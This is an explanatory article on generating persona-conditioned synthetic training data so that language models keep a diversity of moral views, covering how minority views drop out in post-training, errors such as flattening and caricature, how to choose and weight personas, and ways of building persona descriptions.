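# Generating training data from simulated personas to preserve diversity of moral views

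## What persona-conditioned training data is and what it is meant to prevent

Persona-conditioned training data is training text that a language model writes while playing described people. It is a kind of synthetic data, which is training text written by a model rather than by people. The developer assembles a set of personas, usually sampled to resemble some population, and has a *generating model* answer questions as each of them. The developer then trains a *final model* on those answers, in the hope that it will keep moral views that ordinary synthetic data tends to lose. This depends on the generating model reproducing how members of a small community actually reason, when it might just as easily reproduce a stereotype of them. If it does reproduce their reasoning, developers will be tempted to stop asking the real people, which raises other difficulties.

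### Post-training and self-generated data

Developers build a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and picks up some of the range of opinion in it. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between responses to train a second model to score responses as those people would, then trains the assistant to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant on the same kind of choices without a scoring model.

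All these methods need many example responses, and people write slowly, so developers have an existing model write many of them. They then discard the ones that raters or an automatic judge score badly and train on the rest. If the examples all give the same answer, this does no harm in arithmetic, where every good example should, but on a moral question that divides people it leaves out some of their views.

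Take the question whether an adult child must take in an ageing parent, and an invented population of three groups that disagree about it:

| Group | Share of population | Agree that the child must | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 30% | 24.0 points |
| B | 18% | 55% | 9.9 points |
| C | 2% | 90% | 1.8 points |
| Everyone | 100% | 35.7% | 35.7 points |

Of 1,000 people, 357 agree, and only 18 of those belong to group C. Without group C, the share who agree would fall from 35.7% to 34.6%, a change few people would notice.

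### How minority views drop out

The loss of diversity begins with how a post-trained model answers. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) called GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 200 times with instructions to return answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time. It returned A every time. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it correctly gave 70 and 30, so the model retains the minority answer even though it almost never gives it.

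Post-training seems responsible for much of this. Jang and colleagues studied OLMo-2, a model family whose developers released every intermediate stage, and measured the mismatch between requested and actual proportions on a scale from 0 (perfect match) to 1. It was 0.24 after pretraining, 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final round of reinforcement learning. Pretrained models were also unreliable samplers, so post-training worsens an existing weakness. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found the same trend in opinion surveys. On a different measure of mismatch, the distance between the answers of Google's Gemma and those of US respondents was 0.36 before post-training and 0.52 after it. The procedure that picks each word can add to the effect. Common decoding methods favour likely sequences, so even a perfect model of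 human text would over-produce the most common cases, as *ForTIFAI* (2025) points out. A model asked the question about the parent 1,000 times may therefore deny the duty nearly 1,000 times, whereas the invented population would deny it 643 times.

Human raters then choose among this narrow range of answers. They tend to prefer text that feels familiar, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias, so they are more likely to reject the few unusual answers the model wrote. They also cannot choose answers they are never shown. In work on the Community Alignment dataset, a collection of people's choices among model responses, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the default answers of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B overwhelmingly favored self-expression values, and that this skewed the recorded human preferences the same way.

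The next model learns from what is left, and its output may feed the one after. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out where such a loop leads. In each round a model produces K candidates, someone picks one with a probability that rises with its reward r(x), a number for how much the picker likes it, and the next model trains on the picks alone. When K is large, the probability of an output x changes from round t to the next as

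$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}$$

Outputs with above-average appeal become more common at the expense of the rest. The variance of the reward provably goes to zero, so in the end only the best-liked outputs remain.

A slight preference among raters is enough to start this. Suppose the model starts by answering "yes" to the question about the parent at the true rate of 35.7%, and raters prefer "no" answers by 0.2 units of reward. Shown one of each, they would pick "no" 55% of the time. Under the formula, the share of "yes" answers falls to 17% after five rounds and to 7% after ten.

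Rare views can also disappear by chance, without any preference against them. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) lists finite sampling, which cuts off improbable data, as one of two causes of model collapse, the progressive loss of rare cases when models train on model output. In 100 texts drawn at random from the invented population, there is a 13% chance that none comes from group C and an 82% chance that none comes from a member of C who rejects the duty.

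It is unclear how well the loop describes real training. Ferbach and colleagues' collapse result assumes a model of unlimited capacity, and their experiments use toy data and small images, not text. Developers also rarely train only on selected synthetic data, and Ferbach and colleagues show that mixing in real data at every round keeps the model within a bounded distance of the best fit to that data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping earlier data prevented complete collapse, but also work in which feedback loops degraded minority groups disproportionately. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), a position paper, predicts that dominant viewpoints will become more prevalent with each generation of models. Outright collapse of a commercial model looks unlikely, but a slow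 loss of something like group C is more plausible and harder to spot. Such a loss may not require selection. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) reports that ordinary helpfulness training eroded a compassion for animals that earlier training had instilled, apparently because the later data never addressed it.

### The remedy, with an example

If the problem starts with a single default voice, one can try having the generating model write in many voices. This is called persona conditioning, which means telling a model to write or answer as a described person.

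Suppose a woman writes that her 81-year-old father can no longer live alone, and asks whether she has to take him in. Without a persona, a model will typically reply that no universal obligation exists, that she should weigh her own health and finances, and that home help or residential care might suit them both. The model could instead answer as three people, one from each invented group. A nurse from group A says no. She has watched exhausted daughters turn into bad carers, and thinks the woman owes her father good care from whoever gives it best. A retired bus driver from group B says yes. His parents took in his grandmother, and he would feel he was breaking a promise if he didn't do the same for them, even though he never made one. A shopkeeper from group C also says yes, but objects to the question. In the shopkeeper's view, the house belongs to the family, so it isn't up to the daughter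 whether to admit her father, and the siblings only have to decide which of them he lives with first.

The bus driver and the shopkeeper share a *stance*, which is the verdict without the reasons. They would give the same answer in a survey, but their reasons have little in common. If the data kept both verdicts but had both men say that family is important, it would lose most of what made the second persona worth adding.

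Some theory supports the remedy, though it concerns who selects the answers rather than who writes them. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) modifies the loop above in one way, by randomly choosing which of two preferences to apply at each selection step, with probability q of choosing the first. Under the paper's assumptions, the model no longer collapses onto one preference. It keeps a mix, in which the first preference's share approaches q as the overlap between the two shrinks. The guarantee is weakest for small groups. When q is 2%, the required condition holds only if people with the first preference would choose their own kind of answer over the majority's at odds above 50 to 1. Still, the result is a reason to worry about the judge as well as the writer, since a single filter based on the majority's preference could discard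 the shopkeeper's answer.

A more direct worry is that post-training may weaken the ability that personas rely on. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, distinguish a narrow default from a loss of *steerability*, meaning how closely a model can express a viewpoint on request. They trained three models toward one side of cultural disagreements such as individualism versus collectivism. Under SFT, nearly all default answers came from the favoured side within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. With more training, the models also stopped following explicit instructions to answer from the other side, mostly because they could no longer identify that side's answers. Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. Practice at recognising each side's answers reversed much of the loss. The training was one-sided by design, so the experiment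 does not measure any deployed model. Going back to a pretrained model also has a drawback, since *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found such models better at adopting viewpoints and matching distributions but poor at following instructions.

Personas also do not stop models from repeating a single answer. When Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same survey question 50 times, 57% of persona–question pairs produced an identical answer every time. This may be right for a persona that represents one individual, since most people do not change their minds between askings. But each of their personas consisted of six demographic labels and had to represent everyone who fit them.

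### From simulated respondents to training data

The technique came out of political science. In *Out of One, Many* (2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues asked whether OpenAI's GPT-3 could stand in for survey respondents. If asked directly how Americans vote, GPT-3 would give answers that reflect whoever writes on the internet. So they took real respondents from the American National Election Studies, turned each one's answers into a short first-person *backstory* (a typical line is "Politically, I am a strong Republican"), and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about that person's vote. They kept the model's P(V|B), the probability of a vote given a backstory, but replaced the model's own mix of backstories, P(B), with the survey's. The survey's mix is the *target distribution*, the spread of people or views that a set of personas should have. They named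 the method silicon sampling. It works only to the extent that the model's answers for a given background show the patterns found among real people of that background, a property they call algorithmic fidelity.

Simulated and reported votes correlated at 0.90 for 2012, 0.92 for 2016 and 0.94 for 2020. These figures are less striking because the backstories included party identification. Among strong partisans, whose votes can be predicted almost entirely from their party, the correlation was 0.99 or higher. Among pure independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02 in the three years. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) obtained different simulated participants by changing only the surname and title in the prompt.

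The aim of both projects was to study people. Others then began to use simulated answers as training data. One example is PersonaHub, a 2024 collection of a billion short personas for varying synthetic data. Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2025) focused on values in *PERSONA*. They built 1,586 personas from US census records and added personality traits and quirks. GPT-4 answered each question without a persona, as a proxy for the "representative" user, then rewrote the answer to suit one persona. The resulting 317,200 pairs have the form that DPO needs. The design assumes that the persona always prefers the rewritten answer. When GPT-4 checked this, the assumption held 96% of the time, but GPT-4 had also written the answers. In the human check, 80 paid participants also imitated the personas, so it did not test whether people who fit a description would recognise themselves in the answers.

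### Flattening, caricature and misportrayal

*Flattening* means that simulated people differ less than real people do, either between groups or within one. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) attributes it to the training objective, which rewards likelier text and so tends to erase differences such as those between Black women and white women. *Caricature* is the opposite error, in which simulated groups differ more, or more stereotypically, than real ones. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) describes a caricature as making a group recognisable by exaggerating what distinguishes it. In the paper's example, GPT-4 turned to identity and activism when writing about computers and electronics as a nonbinary person, but kept to the topic when writing as an unspecified "person".

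*Misportrayal* occurs when a simulated member of a group sounds like an outsider's idea of that group. Wang and colleagues say this happens because people seldom state their identity when they write, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often comes from someone sighted. For example, when GPT-4 was asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it remarked that it could not fully see the crowds at the border.

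*Cultural Divergence Preservation* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measures between-group errors on one scale by dividing the difference among simulated groups by the difference among real ones. A result below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature. Either error can occur with little or no change in the overall percentage who agree. If all three invented groups agreed at 35.7%, the total would be exactly right, but the simulation would have erased the differences between them. If group C agreed at 100% instead of 90%, the total would rise only to 35.9%, but the simulation would caricature C by placing it too far from the other groups and flatten it by removing its dissenters. Misportrayal can also occur without changing any of these numbers.

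### Three kinds of pluralism

Developers still have to choose what the final model should do with these views, and Sorensen and colleagues supplied the standard terms for the options. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, so the woman would hear both the nurse's case and the shopkeeper's in one reply. A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully adopts a viewpoint on request. A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, which here means saying yes about 357 times in 1,000.

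A model that answers in proportion to the population would give Group C's view in about 20 of 1,000 replies. An Overton pluralistic model would include the view every time if it counts as reasonable. To count, a view needs suggestive evidence or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population", and 2% may not be enough. A steerable model helps only users who know what to ask for. Sorensen and colleagues do not consider proportional answers always desirable. A model that gives them will often repeat common opinions even when they are harmful, somebody has to pick the population, and few businesses want customer support to answer at random.

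Most of the evidence on simulated people, however, concerns proportions, because it comes from survey simulation, where there are human answers to compare with. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names two widely used benchmarks, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, which draw their questions from large public surveys. A survey simulation only has to get the percentages right, and personas may not even be the best way to do that. Jang and colleagues came closer to real survey results when they had the model estimate the percentages directly (a mismatch of 0.22) than when they used personas (0.46). Data for training a pluralistic model also has to supply reasons for the model to learn from, which percentages don't contain. The survey's proportions may also be a poor guide to how many texts each group should write. If group C writes 2% of a set of 10,000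 texts, it contributes 200, of which about 20 come from members who reject the duty.

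## Choosing whose views to sample and in what proportions

Sampling personas in proportion to the population usually works for simulating a survey, but in training data it can leave out small groups and uncommon views within them. Of 1,000 personas drawn at random from the invented population, about 20 belong to group C, and about 2 of those reject the duty to take in a parent. In 14% of such samples, no one from group C would reject that duty. A group that makes up 0.1% of the population would be missing entirely 37% of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. Fixed proportional quotas would guarantee that the group is included, but with only one persona.

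### Dividing a thousand personas

The table applies five rules to the same population.

| Rule | A | B | C | Members of C who reject the duty | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to population | 800 | 180 | 20 | 2 | 35.7% |
| Proportional, but at least 100 per group | 735 | 165 | 100 | 10 | 40.1% |
| Equal numbers per group | 333 | 333 | 333 | 33 | 58.3% |
| Coverage (equal numbers per group and verdict) | 333 | 333 | 333 | 167 | 50.0% |
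| Extra weight for disagreement within a group | 793 | 194 | 13 | 1 | 35.6% |

Under proportional sampling every real person counts once. It also keeps overall agreement at 35.7%, which a distributionally pluralistic model has to learn.

Equal numbers make more sense if the final model should learn how each group reasons, because a small community's ethics probably take as many examples to learn as a large one's. But equal thirds turn a population that mostly denies the duty into one that mostly affirms it. The result also depends on how the developer divides the population into groups. Counting two branches of group C separately would raise agreement to 66%, and splitting group A in two would lower it to 51%. Setting a minimum per group is a compromise that leaves most of the population denying the duty.

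A developer can also sample equally and correct the proportions afterwards, by counting each text from group A 2.4 times in training, each from B 0.54 times and each from C 0.06 times. This returns overall agreement to 35.7%. Group C's texts have the combined influence of 20 texts, as before, but there are 333 of them, so the training data at least includes more of the group's variety.

Coverage means having some personas at every position that people hold, however rare. This suits an Overton pluralistic model. The 50% in the table is an artefact, since half the personas say yes whatever the population thinks. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that generating many distinct personas does not show how common each one is.

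The last rule, Neyman allocation, comes from survey statistics. It gives each group interviews in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its answers, because a few interviews are enough in a group whose members all say the same thing. If a share p of a group agrees, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.46 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.30 for C. Group C gets fewer personas than under proportional sampling because the rule minimises the error in the overall percentage, which group C hardly affects.

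Extra weight for disagreement may work better when it goes to contested questions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested *Demographic Pluralism*, a method for predicting survey answers, on GlobalOpinionQA. In 57% of the country–question pairs, no answer had more than 60% support, and the method's gains over simpler ones came mainly from these pairs. So it seems sensible to ask more personas about contested questions. One risk is that a question on which only one small group dissents will look settled in national percentages.

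### Testing different weights

Wu and colleagues also compared weighting rules. They built demographic groups from public statistics, had small open models predict each group's answers, and averaged the predictions by population share, equally, or with more weight on smaller groups. Equal weighting matched each country's real percentages slightly better overall than population weighting, even though population shares should suit that goal best. With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the mismatch with GlobalOpinionQA was 0.268 under equal weights and 0.275 under population weights, where 0 is a perfect match.

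Part of the explanation seems to be that the models predicted larger groups less accurately, so population weights gave more influence to the worse predictions. This is a reason to weight groups by how accurately the model predicts them, but it has little bearing on fairness. Wu and colleagues deny that equal weighting is a universal fairness rule. Equal weighting would do more harm than good in the invented population, where giving each group a third of the weight was enough by itself to put the total off by 22.6 points.

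A developer can also direct effort to the people whom the generating model represents worst. In the setting that Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) study in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, a model has guessed each persona's preferences between pairs of responses, and a limited budget buys the true answer for a fifth of the pairs. Each purchase goes roughly where this product is largest:

$$s \times w \times (U + 0.5)^{\rho - 1}$$

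Here *s* is the error that the true answer should remove, *w* is a fixed weight for people the developer wants to favour, and *U* is how accurately the data already represent the persona, from 0 to 1. The parameter ρ sets how much poor representation affects a persona's priority. At ρ = 1 it has no effect, while at ρ = −5 a persona with *U* = 0.77 gets 26% more priority than one with *U* = 0.82.

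Doubling *w* for a random tenth of the personas improved the accuracy of their data by 9 to 10 points. It also used over a third of the budget and lowered accuracy on average and for the worst-represented tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 then recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points of accuracy for the worst-represented tenth.

Very little of this remained after training. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues checked, changing *w* and ρ moved the final model's average accuracy by at most 0.13 points for any group they tracked. The "true" answers in these collections were synthetic, and the test was preference prediction, so the experiment does not establish how allocation affects moral views. It does suggest that changing a dataset's proportions a lot can change the model only a little.

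### Matching combinations of attributes

Developers seldom know how common each combination of attributes is in the population. Statistical offices publish the shares of women, graduates and people over 70 more readily than the share of women over 70 with a degree, so persona sets often match the population on each attribute separately.

Suppose that 20% of an invented population of 1,000 people lives in the countryside, but 18 of the 20 members of group C do. A generator that assigns group and residence independently gets the total for group C and the total for rural residents right, but it produces only 4 rural members of C and 16 urban ones. If the group's view of family developed around shared farmhouses, most of the personas who express it will live in city flats.

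In April 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA released Nemotron-Personas-Korea, a dataset of a million fictional Koreans with attributes drawn from a statistical model and descriptions written by a language model. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found that age, sex and province each match official statistics closely. However, the dataset's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study influence occupation independently. In the three most male-dominated job categories (managers, craft workers and machine operators), the share of women among the personas is 2.1 to 3.0 times the official share.

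Military service is further from the official figures, which imply that 26–29% of men aged 19 to 22 are on active duty, whereas only 1.1% of the male personas aged 19 to 25 are. Using the set to collect young Koreans' views on conscription would therefore include hardly any conscripts. The occupational result is less certain because its size depends on how one codes the job titles. Bae also notes that a deliberate attempt to avoid stereotypes would produce the same pattern.

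Wu and colleagues also multiply single-attribute shares, then have a language model remove implausible combinations. They acknowledge that this filter can exclude real minorities. A model trained on little text about a small community may well classify its members as implausible.

### Measuring the distance from a population

*Total variation distance* (TVD) sums up the gap between a persona set and a population in one number. For each category *c*, take the difference between its share *q(c)* among the personas and its share *p(c)* in the population, add up the absolute differences, and halve the sum:

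$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} |q(c) - p(c)|$$

Equal thirds are 46.7 points from the invented population, which is half the sum of 46.7, 15.3 and 31.3. This distance is also the largest possible error in the share of any subgroup formed from the categories. That guarantee is useful but does little to protect small groups, because deleting group C and scaling up the other two produces a distance of only 2 points.

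Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared Nemotron-Personas-Korea with two sources of population data across 204 combinations of sex, age group and province. The total variation distance (TVD) was 1.81 points from the resident register for April 2026, the month of the dataset's release, which is about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. The TVD from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.56 points, about the margin of error of a survey of 30,000.

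Both comparisons used the same personas, but the official statistics counted different groups of people at different times. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the share of registered adults aged 70 and over rose from 15.2% to 16.3%, and the register's distribution shifted by 1.60 points. A persona set can therefore fit well when its makers collect their statistics but be out of date by the time anyone uses it.

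Song and Hong then tried to correct the gap by reweighting. *Raking*, which adjusts the weights until the totals for sex, age and province each match their targets, cut the distance from 1.81 to 0.73 points. Giving each of the 204 combinations of sex, age group and province its own weight cut it to zero by construction. This was possible because every combination contained at least 246 personas, and the weights were mild, between 0.87 and 1.24. With single years of age instead of age groups, 25 combinations were empty, and reweighting cannot fill them. Reweighting by sex, age and province also doesn't correct occupation, education or the written descriptions, so conscripts are still missing from the personas.

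The right mix of people also does not guarantee the right mix of views. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) found that simulated answers were more accurate for groups whose personas more closely resembled the real respondents, but the link was moderate (a correlation of 0.63, or 0.32 when computed on ranks). In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), personas of Korean citizens missed the real survey answers of their demographic groups by 29 points on average, which makes a 1.81-point gap in composition a minor problem by comparison. On a question about work and family, every persona chose an option that 61% of real respondents chose.

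### Choosing personas by their answers

If correct labels do not produce correct answers, a developer can select personas by the answers instead. Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025) do this in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*. They collected people's posts on Reddit, Twitter and blogs and had a language model write more than 160,000 short character descriptions from them. A model then filled in a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, as each persona. For comparison they had the answers of a million real people from 223 countries and regions. For a persona whose answers are *x*, they estimated the ratio

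$$w(x) = \frac{r_{\text{human}}(x)}{r_{\text{persona}}(x)}$$

between how common such answers are among real people and how common they are among the personas. If 6% of people but only 2% of personas answer in a certain way, the ratio is 3. They kept the 70% of personas with the highest ratios. A second step, based on a technique called optimal transport, matched these to real respondents and favoured the personas whose answers lay closest to their matches.

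Compared with the best earlier persona set, the final 5,000 personas reduced the mismatch in personality by 38% to 50%, depending on the model that played them, and the mismatch on three other psychological questionnaires by 33%. Most of the improvement on the other questionnaires came from the source material rather than the fitting. A random selection from the same pool had an average mismatch of 0.239 on them, and the fitted selection had 0.226, only 5% lower. On the personality test, fitting reduced the mismatch by 29%. Matching a population's mix of personality traits, such as extraversion, is therefore unlikely to reproduce its mix of views on topics such as ageing parents.

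Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, reject matching as the aim. Rare people cause many of the failures that a simulation ought to reveal, they argue, and a measure of overall fit barely registers them. Their project, at Google DeepMind, optimises a program that writes personas for any topic. It works as follows:

1. A language model writes 50 questionnaires on different topics, each with two or three axes along which people differ.
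2. The program picks a position on every axis for each of 25 personas, and a model expands each set of positions into a full description.
3. The personas answer the questionnaire, and six measures score how widely their answers spread. One of them is the size of the largest empty region.
4. AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites code and keeps the versions that score best, improves the program over 500 rounds.

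The best programs ended up spacing the positions evenly along the axes. They also described personas by their beliefs and decision-making habits, whereas one of the starting programs had used childhood memories.

Paglieri and colleagues compared 100 personas with 1,000 real people on a Big Five test not used in the optimisation. The personas covered 62.9% of the human distribution, against 51.5% for NVIDIA's persona set, which follows US demographics. Few were unrealistic, as 98% fell within the range of real answers. They also matched the shape of the human distribution better, with a divergence of 0.99 against 3.00 for NVIDIA's set. Spreading personas out improves this match because ordinary personas cluster too tightly around agreeable, typical answers. Real people scored the same way cover 91.1%, so the personas still miss much of the human range.

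Paglieri and colleagues add that a developer who has covered the full range can always resample it to match a particular population. This works only for positions on the axes, which a language model chose. The shopkeeper objects to the question itself, so a persona set could cover the whole scale from weak duty to strong duty and still leave him out.

### Country, world or users

Every rule so far assumes the population has already been chosen. The usual choice is a country, because countries have good statistics and because law and custom on matters such as the care of parents are largely national. Someone still has to decide who counts as part of the country's population. The Korean census counted 1.93 million foreign residents aged 19 and over in 2024, about 4% of adults and twice the share of group C. The resident register excludes them but includes Koreans who live abroad.

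A world sample suits a model that people use everywhere, and it gives each person the same weight regardless of country. But small nations would barely appear in it, since India and China would supply about a third of the personas and Iceland about one in 20,000. If the invented population were a country of 50 million, group C would have a million members but only an 11% chance of appearing in a world sample of 1,000 personas. Some datasets therefore give countries equal weight and sample people proportionally within them. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) do this in *PLURAL*, with 100 survey respondents from each of 20 countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* likewise offers a version of its human data that balances age, gender and ethnicity within each country, which lowers the share of men in the Indian sample from 69% to 54%.

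The developer could instead sample the model's users, since its answers affect them directly. But people whose views the model handles badly may stop using it, and the next sample would then contain fewer of them. The model also affects people who never use it, such as a father whose daughter asks it for advice.

### Demographics or moral views

Outsiders can check a demographic sample against official statistics, and nobody has to decide in advance which moral positions exist. But demographic sampling works badly when a disagreement does not follow demographic lines. If group C is a religious community with members of every age and in every province, a sample balanced by age and province may contain too few of them. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns against treating a community as an ordinary demographic category, since shared practices or norms may define it.

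Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, tested value-based personas in ten countries. They turned real World Values Survey respondents' answers on religion, authority, family and similar matters into short descriptions of their values, then had models answer other questions from the survey as those people. The error was lower than with demographic descriptions for most combinations of model and country. The gains were largest in countries that models usually represent poorly, such as Ghana. Naming the country helped demographic personas a great deal but value personas only a little, presumably because the values already conveyed most of what the country's name would have suggested.

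This is fairly good evidence for sampling by view to predict percentages, but weaker evidence for doing so to generate training data, because the descriptions and the test questions came from the same survey. A persona described as believing that children must house their parents may simply repeat that belief, since the description includes no details of a life that could supply a reason for it. Sampling by view also requires a survey that asked about the view.

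Sampling whole respondents, with their values and circumstances together, avoids some of these problems and keeps the real combinations of attributes. But it can only draw on the people surveyed, and a national sample of 1,200 would contain about 24 members of group C, of whom 2 or 3 would reject the duty.

### Views the developer thinks harmful

Any of these rules will eventually select someone whose views the developer finds repugnant. Hu and colleagues dealt with this during data cleaning, before building any personas. They used a language model to label each post as harmful or harmless, with violence and privacy violations as examples of harm, and dropped the harmful ones. The precaution is understandable, but it may also leave fewer people in the sample who write about violence because they have lived through it.

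The first reason to include such views is accuracy, since a sample that leaves out people with objectionable views misrepresents the population. Judgments of harm are also moral views, usually those of the majority or the developer. Someone could reasonably call the shopkeeper's position harmful because daughters do most of the caring and he gives them no say in it. But a developer who removed his position for that reason would delete the reasoning that the personas were supposed to preserve. A model that has not been trained on the reasons for a view will also be poor at explaining it or arguing with someone who holds it.

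However, a distributionally pluralistic model trained on this data would sometimes voice a cruel minority opinion to people who had not asked for it, harming those the opinion targets. Using personas adds another problem. The generating model writes the text, so if it misportrays a community, the data will attribute to real people a cruelty they do not share. Such an error does more damage when the view is more offensive.

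The two sides disagree more about a model's default answers than about its abilities. A developer can include a view in examples where the model describes or adopts it on request, and leave it out of examples that shape the model's default answers. It also helps to distinguish views that others consider wrong from text that urges violence against someone, because excluding such text probably removes little moral reasoning.

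When stating the target distribution, the developer should list what was excluded and how many texts were removed from each group. If a harm filter rejected 5% of the texts from groups A and B and half of those from group C, group C's share would fall from 2% to 1.1%, while overall agreement would fall by only about half a point.

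## Building personas from labels, backstories, survey answers or interviews

Once the developer knows whose views to sample, they need to give the generating model a description of each person. The description can be a line of census categories or the transcript of a two-hour conversation. The table shows how six methods might describe the invented shopkeeper from group C.

| Method | What the generating model might receive | Where the detail comes from |
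|---|---|---|
| Demographic labels | Man, 58, married, rural, shop owner, group C | Statistics or a survey record |
| One-line persona | A village shopkeeper who runs a hardware store with his brothers | A model, prompted by a web page |
| Census profile with description | The labels, plus: he keeps the accounts by hand, distrusts new suppliers and hopes his niece will take over | Statistics for the labels, a model for the rest |
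| Matched life story | "I was born over the shop, the third of five. We never had much, but the door was always open." | A model; the developer then matches the story to a real person's labels |
| Survey twin | Finishes what he starts: agree strongly. Is easily upset: disagree. (And about 500 more answers) | The shopkeeper |
| Interview-grounded agent | "When Mother couldn't manage the stairs, nobody asked whether she could come. We argued about who had the downstairs room." | The shopkeeper |

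Only the interview contains the thought that sets his view apart from the bus driver's.

### Personas with no real individual behind them

Demographic labels take the least work to use. The developer draws a combination of attributes from statistics, or copies one from a survey respondent, and puts it in front of the question. The persona's views on ageing parents then come entirely from the model's associations with those labels.

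The associations can be strong enough to override evidence about the person. In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested eleven open models on a Pew survey about economic inequality. They gave the models eight of each respondent's earlier answers and a demographic record that sometimes belonged to somebody else. Respondents with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own investments such as stocks outside a retirement account than those with incomes of $30,000 to $50,000. When the records were swapped, the typical model predicted a gap of 51 points between people labelled with those two incomes, but only 2 points between people who actually had them.

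PersonaHub describes each persona in a short phrase instead of labels. Ge and colleagues (2024) showed a language model a web page and asked who would be likely to read or write it. They then asked who might be close to that person, which added people who seldom appear online, such as a nurse's young patient. Each persona takes one short model call. Typical results are "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy" and a Polish political science student living in Tarnowskie Góry. Most of the phrases give the persona a job or an interest but no moral outlook, so the model has to fill that in.

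Who is in the collection also depends on the web. Han and Heo (2025), in *Not All Personas Are Worth It*, had GPT-4o mini check whether 200,000 of these personas fit life in South Korea. The model rejected 57% of them and then rewrote those. A Polish student became a South Korean student in Seoul, and a filmmaker who admired Danny Boyle now admired Bong Joon-ho. Edits like these change the names but don't show how a Korean student might reason differently from a Polish one. Where an edit did involve an opinion, it supplied the expected one, as when a Japanese blogger fond of the politician Taro Aso became a Korean blogger critical of Japan's past actions but open to reconciliation.

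NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, whose Korean edition has the occupation and conscription problems described above, starts from official statistics. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, describe the steps for the US edition:

1. A statistical model built from census tables and name frequencies draws a combination of attributes.
2. A separate source adds a description of the persona's Big Five personality traits.
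3. A language model expands these into a structured profile.
4. A second call turns the profile into written personas for different contexts.

The US edition has a million personas in more than 560 occupations. A language model can't be trusted with the first step, since a version that left everything to the model failed to reproduce even the distribution of ages. Each persona takes two model calls, and each country needs its own statistical work. The finished sets are public, and developers already train on data made with them. The research institute Ai2 used the US edition to generate about 220,000 instruction-following examples for each of the fine-tuning mixtures of its Olmo 3 Think models.

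Anthology (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) builds personas from whole life stories. A pretrained model answers an open-ended prompt such as "Tell me about yourself" thousands of times, and each answer becomes a backstory. Because a story may not mention its narrator's age or party, the model then answers demographic questions several times as each narrator, which gives a probability for every attribute. A matching algorithm pairs each real survey respondent with a story whose narrator probably shares their attributes, and the model answers the survey with that story in its prompt. On three Pew surveys, the simulated answers were up to 18% closer to the real distributions than those from earlier methods.

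This requires a long text and a batch of short questions for each persona, but no new contact with people. Argyle and colleagues' backstories restated what a respondent had told a survey. Anthology's stories contain far more detail, but the events in them did not happen to the respondent. A member of group C would be matched with a narrator of about the right age and religion, but the narrator's family might live very differently from a group C family.

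### Personas built from one person's answers

A digital twin is a persona meant to reproduce one particular person. The best-known public collection, Twin-2K-500, holds the answers of more than 2,000 Americans to over 500 questions. To make a twin, the developer puts all of one person's answers into the prompt, about 128,000 characters, and has the model answer new questions as that person. A summary a tenth as long produced similar results, so the twins need not be expensive to run. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) lists 279 questions on personality, 85 on cognitive ability, 34 on economic preferences, 14 on demographics and 88 from experiments on biases and pricing. Participants took 145 minutes on average to answer them, spread over four sessions.

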